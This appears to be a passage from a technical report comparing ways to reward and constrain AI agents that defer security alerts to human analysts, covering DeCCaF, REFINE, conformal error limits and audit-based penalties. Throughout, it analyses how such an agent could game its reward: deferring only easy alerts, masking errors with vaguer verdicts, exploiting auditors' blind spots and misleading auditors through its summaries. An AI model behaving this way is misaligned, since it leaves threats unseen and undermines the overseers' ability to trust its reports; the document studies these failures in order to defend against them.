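Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank-account applications generated from anonymised real ones, with nine simulated analysts. They combined two alert rates with three cost ratios and ran 25 variations of each combination. On average, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%, apparently compared with another learning-to-defer method. At the base cost ratio, its cost per 100 alerts was 3.4 at the lower alert rate and 3.19 at the higher one, compared with 4.0 and 3.5 for random assignment. In one of the six scenarios, it did no better than chance, winning 14 of 25 comparisons with random assignment, at least partly because the model of the analysts couldn't predict which of them would be right.

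The experiment gives little direct evidence about selective deferral. The machine and each analyst received about a tenth of the alerts, so humans decided about 90% of them, and the main question was which human should get each one. The training data also came from randomly assigned alerts with known answers. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) observes that deferral methods with workload limits still learn mostly from such prepared data. If a SOC trained DeCCaF only on alerts that an earlier agent chose to defer, its estimates could be badly wrong for the alerts that agent had not deferred.

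### A floor on recall

Another approach is to forbid missed threats in testing and let the agent automate whatever it can within that limit. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, apply it to a language-model agent at a large company. The agent follows a written set of instructions, which a second model repeatedly revises after seeing the agent's mistakes. The aim is to

maximise accuracy, subject to recall = 1,

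where recall is the share of threats that the agent escalates. The system rejects any set of instructions that leads the agent to close even one threat among 100 past alerts. If no set passes, every alert goes to a human.

An agent can't pass this test by closing difficult threats and escalating obvious ones, but it could pass by escalating everything, so the accuracy target is also needed. Chen and colleagues tested the chosen instructions on later alerts, 150 from each of four types. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy.

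| Alert type | Threats among later alerts | Recall | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious processes | 60 | 80.7% | 76% |
| Stolen password hashes | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Command and control | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The agent closed about 12 of the 60 suspicious-process threats, although it had closed none of the 40 in the earlier sample. The same model without special instructions closed about 14, so the floor gave little protection on the type where it mattered most. Two competing methods for revising instructions did worse, with recall of 49% and 58%. The perfect score for command and control is weak evidence, because catching five out of five threats is compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%.

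A perfect record on old alerts therefore does not guarantee the same on new ones, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They propose checking a sample of closed alerts after deployment and writing new instructions from recent records whenever a check finds a missed threat. The agent's own closures must not be counted as analysts' verdicts in those records. The study also treats analysts' decisions as the correct answers, so a threat that analysts routinely dismiss would not count as missed.

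### Error limits on automatic decisions

Zero misses is too strict a target for many queues, and a SOC may prefer to allow a small, stated error rate. It can set such a limit with conformal risk control, which *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes as adjusting a setting, such as a threshold, so that the expected loss on a new case stays below a chosen level.

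For automatic closing, a simple version works as follows:

1. Collect *n* past threats that are representative of future ones, and record the suspicion score that the model gives each.
2. Choose the largest acceptable chance *β* of closing a threat.
3. Let *k* be *β*(*n* + 1), rounded down.
4. Close a new alert only if its score is below the *k*-th lowest score among the past threats.

If the new threat comes from the same source as the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The system closes it only if it takes one of the first *k* places, so the probability of closing it is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most *β*. With 999 past threats and a *β* of 1%, *k* is 10. With fewer than 99 past threats and the same *β*, *k* is zero and the system can't close anything.

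*Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026), a July preprint, uses two such limits. The system closes alerts with low scores, escalates those with high scores, and defers the rest to an analyst. In a simulated SOC, with limits of 1% on closing threats and 1% on escalating harmless alerts, it automated 73.7% of decisions, with measured error rates of 1.01% and 0.99%. It deferred the roughly 26% of alerts that were hardest for the machine to classify, rather than the easy ones, and about half of these were threats. The abstract gives no figures on how well analysts would do on them.

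The preprint also tested four classifiers on network traffic from a different dataset than the one used in training. After recalibration with labelled examples of the new traffic, the classifiers whose accuracy fell most deferred between 79% and 99% of alerts. The lost accuracy led to more human reviews rather than hidden errors. But a SOC with time to review 100 of every 1,000 alerts can't handle 790 or more. If the overflow keeps the predictor's verdict, as unprocessed alerts do in Jalalvand and colleagues' system, the error limit no longer holds.

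#### A limit that the wrong policies can meet

An error limit alone doesn't ensure useful automation. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out that a system can satisfy any such limit by deferring everything. Let *A* now stand for the share of alerts that the system decides automatically, *Q* for its error rate on those, and *R* for automatic errors as a share of all alerts. Then

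*R* = *A* × *Q*.

A limit on *R* does little to limit *Q* when *A* is small. In one of Li's tests, automatic errors made up 3.6% of alerts, within the 5% limit, but the system automated only about 11% of alerts, so roughly a third of its automatic verdicts were wrong.

Li adds a requirement that at least a share *ρ* of alerts be automated. If the share of all alerts that are automated and wrong (*R*) is at most *α*, and the share automated (*A*) is at least *ρ*, then the error rate among automatic verdicts (*Q*) is at most *α*/*ρ*. With *α* = 5% and *ρ* = 80%, at most 6.25% of automatic verdicts are wrong.

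This rules out deferring everything, but not selective deferral. The easy-only policy in the 1,000-alert example automates 90% of alerts and makes automatic errors on 3.8%, so it passes both tests. An error limit can distinguish it from the hard-only policy only if the limit is below the predictor's overall error rate of 3.9%. A 1% limit would reject the easy-only policy and accept the hard-only policy, which makes 9 automatic errors.

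Li also proves that the predictor's errors can only move between three places:

all predictor errors = automatic errors + deferred errors + masked errors.

A masked error is one that a vaguer verdict turns into a correct answer. For example, an agent that reports only "serious" instead of choosing between "critical" and "high" can no longer confuse the two. If an agent chooses how specific its verdicts are, it could mask errors to meet an error limit without getting better at judging alerts, so the SOC should set the categories in advance.

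Li tested conformal limits on six language models, three public datasets and four error limits. The models had to name the technique behind known attacks. In 65 of the 72 combinations, the error rate stayed within the limit in all five random splits of the data. At the 5% limit, the system automatically named the right technique for an average of 83.4% of attacks. In the combination that Li examined most closely, an ordinary threshold tuned on the same data did equally well at the 1% limit. The conformal method's advantage is its guarantee, which depends on several assumptions.

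#### What the guarantee assumes

The past threats used for calibration must resemble future ones, but threats found among deferred alerts may not. Suppose threat scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent has so far closed every alert scoring below 0.2, so all the labelled threats score above that. A threshold set to close at most 1% of the labelled threats would be about 0.208, but it would close almost 21% of all threats. The labels should therefore come from alerts that the agent didn't select. If 0.01% of alerts are attacks, a random sample would need about 990,000 alerts to supply 99 threats.

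The labels also have to be correct, and the scoring model must stay fixed after calibration. Attackers can make past alerts unrepresentative of future ones by changing their methods. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal limits to the harmful actions of agents that operate mobile apps. It notes that dependence over time is a further complication for systems that take many actions in sequence.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the limit applies to an average over possible calibration sets and new alerts, so a particular SOC may exceed it. An average can also hide a high miss rate for one type of threat. Suppose 950 of 1,000 threats are common malware and 50 are thefts of login credentials. A system that closes ten of the credential thefts and none of the malware meets a 1% limit exactly but misses 20% of credential thefts.

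Calibrating each group separately addresses this, and *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) describes it as a way to make every demographic group meet the target. It requires more labels, however. With a 1% limit, each type of threat needs at least 99 past examples before the system may close any alert under that limit, so rare types would go entirely to analysts. The system would also have to know the type of threat before deciding whether an alert is a threat at all. A SOC can avoid that problem by grouping alerts by a visible feature, such as the detector that raised them.

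### Taking choices away from the agent

A SOC can also limit the damage from a bad reward by giving the agent less to decide.

A deferral rule that developers fit to labelled alerts and then freeze cannot learn to exploit a reward, but it can still be a poor rule. The three-out-of-four confidence rule in Jalalvand and colleagues' experiment accepted thousands of wrong verdicts, and a frozen rule also becomes outdated. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* warns that a badly fitted deferral model can jeopardise the whole arrangement, and proposes a version that can flag when it is uncertain whether to defer. A SOC could audit those alerts more often. If the rule relies on a confidence figure from a language model that is still in training, that model can influence which alerts are deferred.

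Training the predictor separately from the deferral rule, on every kind of alert, as Alves and colleagues do, keeps it usable when analysts are away and keeps shadow predictions meaningful. But a predictor trained this way can't specialise and leave one group of alerts to the human. Mozannar and colleagues argue for joint training for this reason. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient method can reliably find a pair of linear rules for predicting and deferring that does much better than guessing, even if some pair makes no errors. Charusaie and Samadi add that training in stages can make some constraints impossible to meet.

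Training the predictor and the deferral agent separately doesn't correct the deferral agent's reward. Jalalvand and colleagues keep the two separate, but their deferral agent is still rewarded for disagreement when analysts make mistakes.

**Mandatory review.** A rule can send some alerts to a human regardless of what the agent has learned, for example those from servers that control every login. Charusaie and Samadi's framework allows forced deferral for chosen inputs, as well as a limit on how often the machine decides cases unlike its training data. Mandatory review protects the most valuable systems but uses up review time. Suppose a mandatory class contains 54 easy alerts and 6 hard ones, and the queue holds 100. Even if the agent fills the other 40 places with hard alerts, the reviews prevent 9.2 errors, compared with 20 if all 100 alerts were hard. The rule is worthwhile only if errors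 in the mandatory class do much more harm than other errors. As with audit rates, the class should depend only on facts that the agent can't change.

**Difficulty adjustment.** If a SOC wants to keep a reward based on reviewed alerts, it can compare the analyst's result with what the predictor would have achieved:

reward for a deferral = expected error rate of the predictor − 1 if the final verdict is wrong.

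An easy alert then earns 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 on average and a hard one 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which is *e* − *h* in each case. But the adjustment has to be fine enough to separate easy alerts from hard ones. If it uses one rate for a category in which half the alerts are easy and half are hard, the expected error rate is 15.5%, so deferring an easy alert earns 0.155 − 0.01 = 0.145 and deferring a hard one earns 0.155 − 0.10 = 0.055. Within that category, the agent is again better off deferring the easy alerts, just as surgeons could pick patients who were healthier than their records suggested.

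Analysts' performance scores need a similar correction. Alves and colleagues warn that a good deferral system may give the hardest cases to its best analyst, who would then look worse than the others. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide data for retraining.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it prevents | What remains possible | Evidence |
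|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-system cost | Free errors on accepted alerts | Wrong prices; needs true answers for every alert | Standard in deferral research, on labelled data |
| Audit-based penalty on accepted and deferred alerts | The same, without checking every alert | Slow learning; errors that auditors miss | Proof of the average; no test on a deferral agent described here |
| Capacity limit (DeCCaF) | Filling a quota with quick alerts | Poor estimates of analysts' skill | Simulated fraud analysts; better than random in five of six scenarios |
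| Recall floor (REFINE) | Closing known threats to save work | Misses on new alerts; escalating too much | Real alerts; recall fell to 80.7% on one of four types |
| Conformal error limit | An average error rate above the limit | Misses concentrated in one group; deferring nearly everything | Simulated SOC and public datasets |
| Fixed deferral rule | Learning to exploit a reward | Confident errors; outdated rules | Mixed results in alert triage |
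| Separate training | A predictor that neglects deferred cases | A flawed reward for the deferral agent | Arguments on both sides |
| Mandatory review | Unseen decisions on chosen alerts | Selective deferral everywhere else; a full queue | Formal framework only |
| Difficulty adjustment | Credit for reviewing easy alerts | Choosing easy alerts within a category | Indirect, from surgeons' report cards |

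Several of these designs compensate for each other's weaknesses. An audit-based penalty gives the agent a reason to defer hard alerts, a capacity limit keeps the queue manageable, and mandatory review protects the few systems where even one miss is unacceptable. The random audits used for the penalty can also provide labels for calibrating an error limit.

### Could an agent game the better reward too?

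Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy reward is hackable, so improving a reward that measures something other than the true cost only makes it harder to game. The audit-based penalty avoids this problem if the audits are random and accurate, because its expected value is then the true cost. The two rank every policy the same way, so the agent can't lower its expected penalty by choosing a policy with a higher true cost.

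Real audits are imperfect, but small errors do limited damage. If the measured cost of every available policy is within *δ* of its true cost, the policy with the lowest measured cost has a true cost at most 2*δ* above the best. In the example with *C* = 14, the hard-only policy costs 366 a day. If *δ* is 50, an agent that minimises measured cost therefore chooses a policy that costs at most 466, which excludes the easy-only policy at 646. More accurate audits shrink this gap, whereas more accurate measurement of analysts' accuracy would only make an agent rewarded for that accuracy choose the easy-only policy more reliably.

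The objection is still partly valid because the bound must hold for every policy that training might find, including policies nobody has thought of. If auditors never recognise a certain kind of attack, the agent is not penalised for accepting those alerts, and training will favour accepting them no matter how many audits the SOC runs. A language model could also mislead auditors through the summaries it writes, so auditors should work from the original logs.

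Holding back half of the random audits as a test wouldn't reveal such a blind spot, because the same auditors would make the same mistakes in both halves. The SOC needs a different kind of check that never enters the reward, such as planted attacks or a few long investigations by specialists. If the measured cost falls during training while these checks reveal more missed attacks, the agent has probably found a weakness in the audits.
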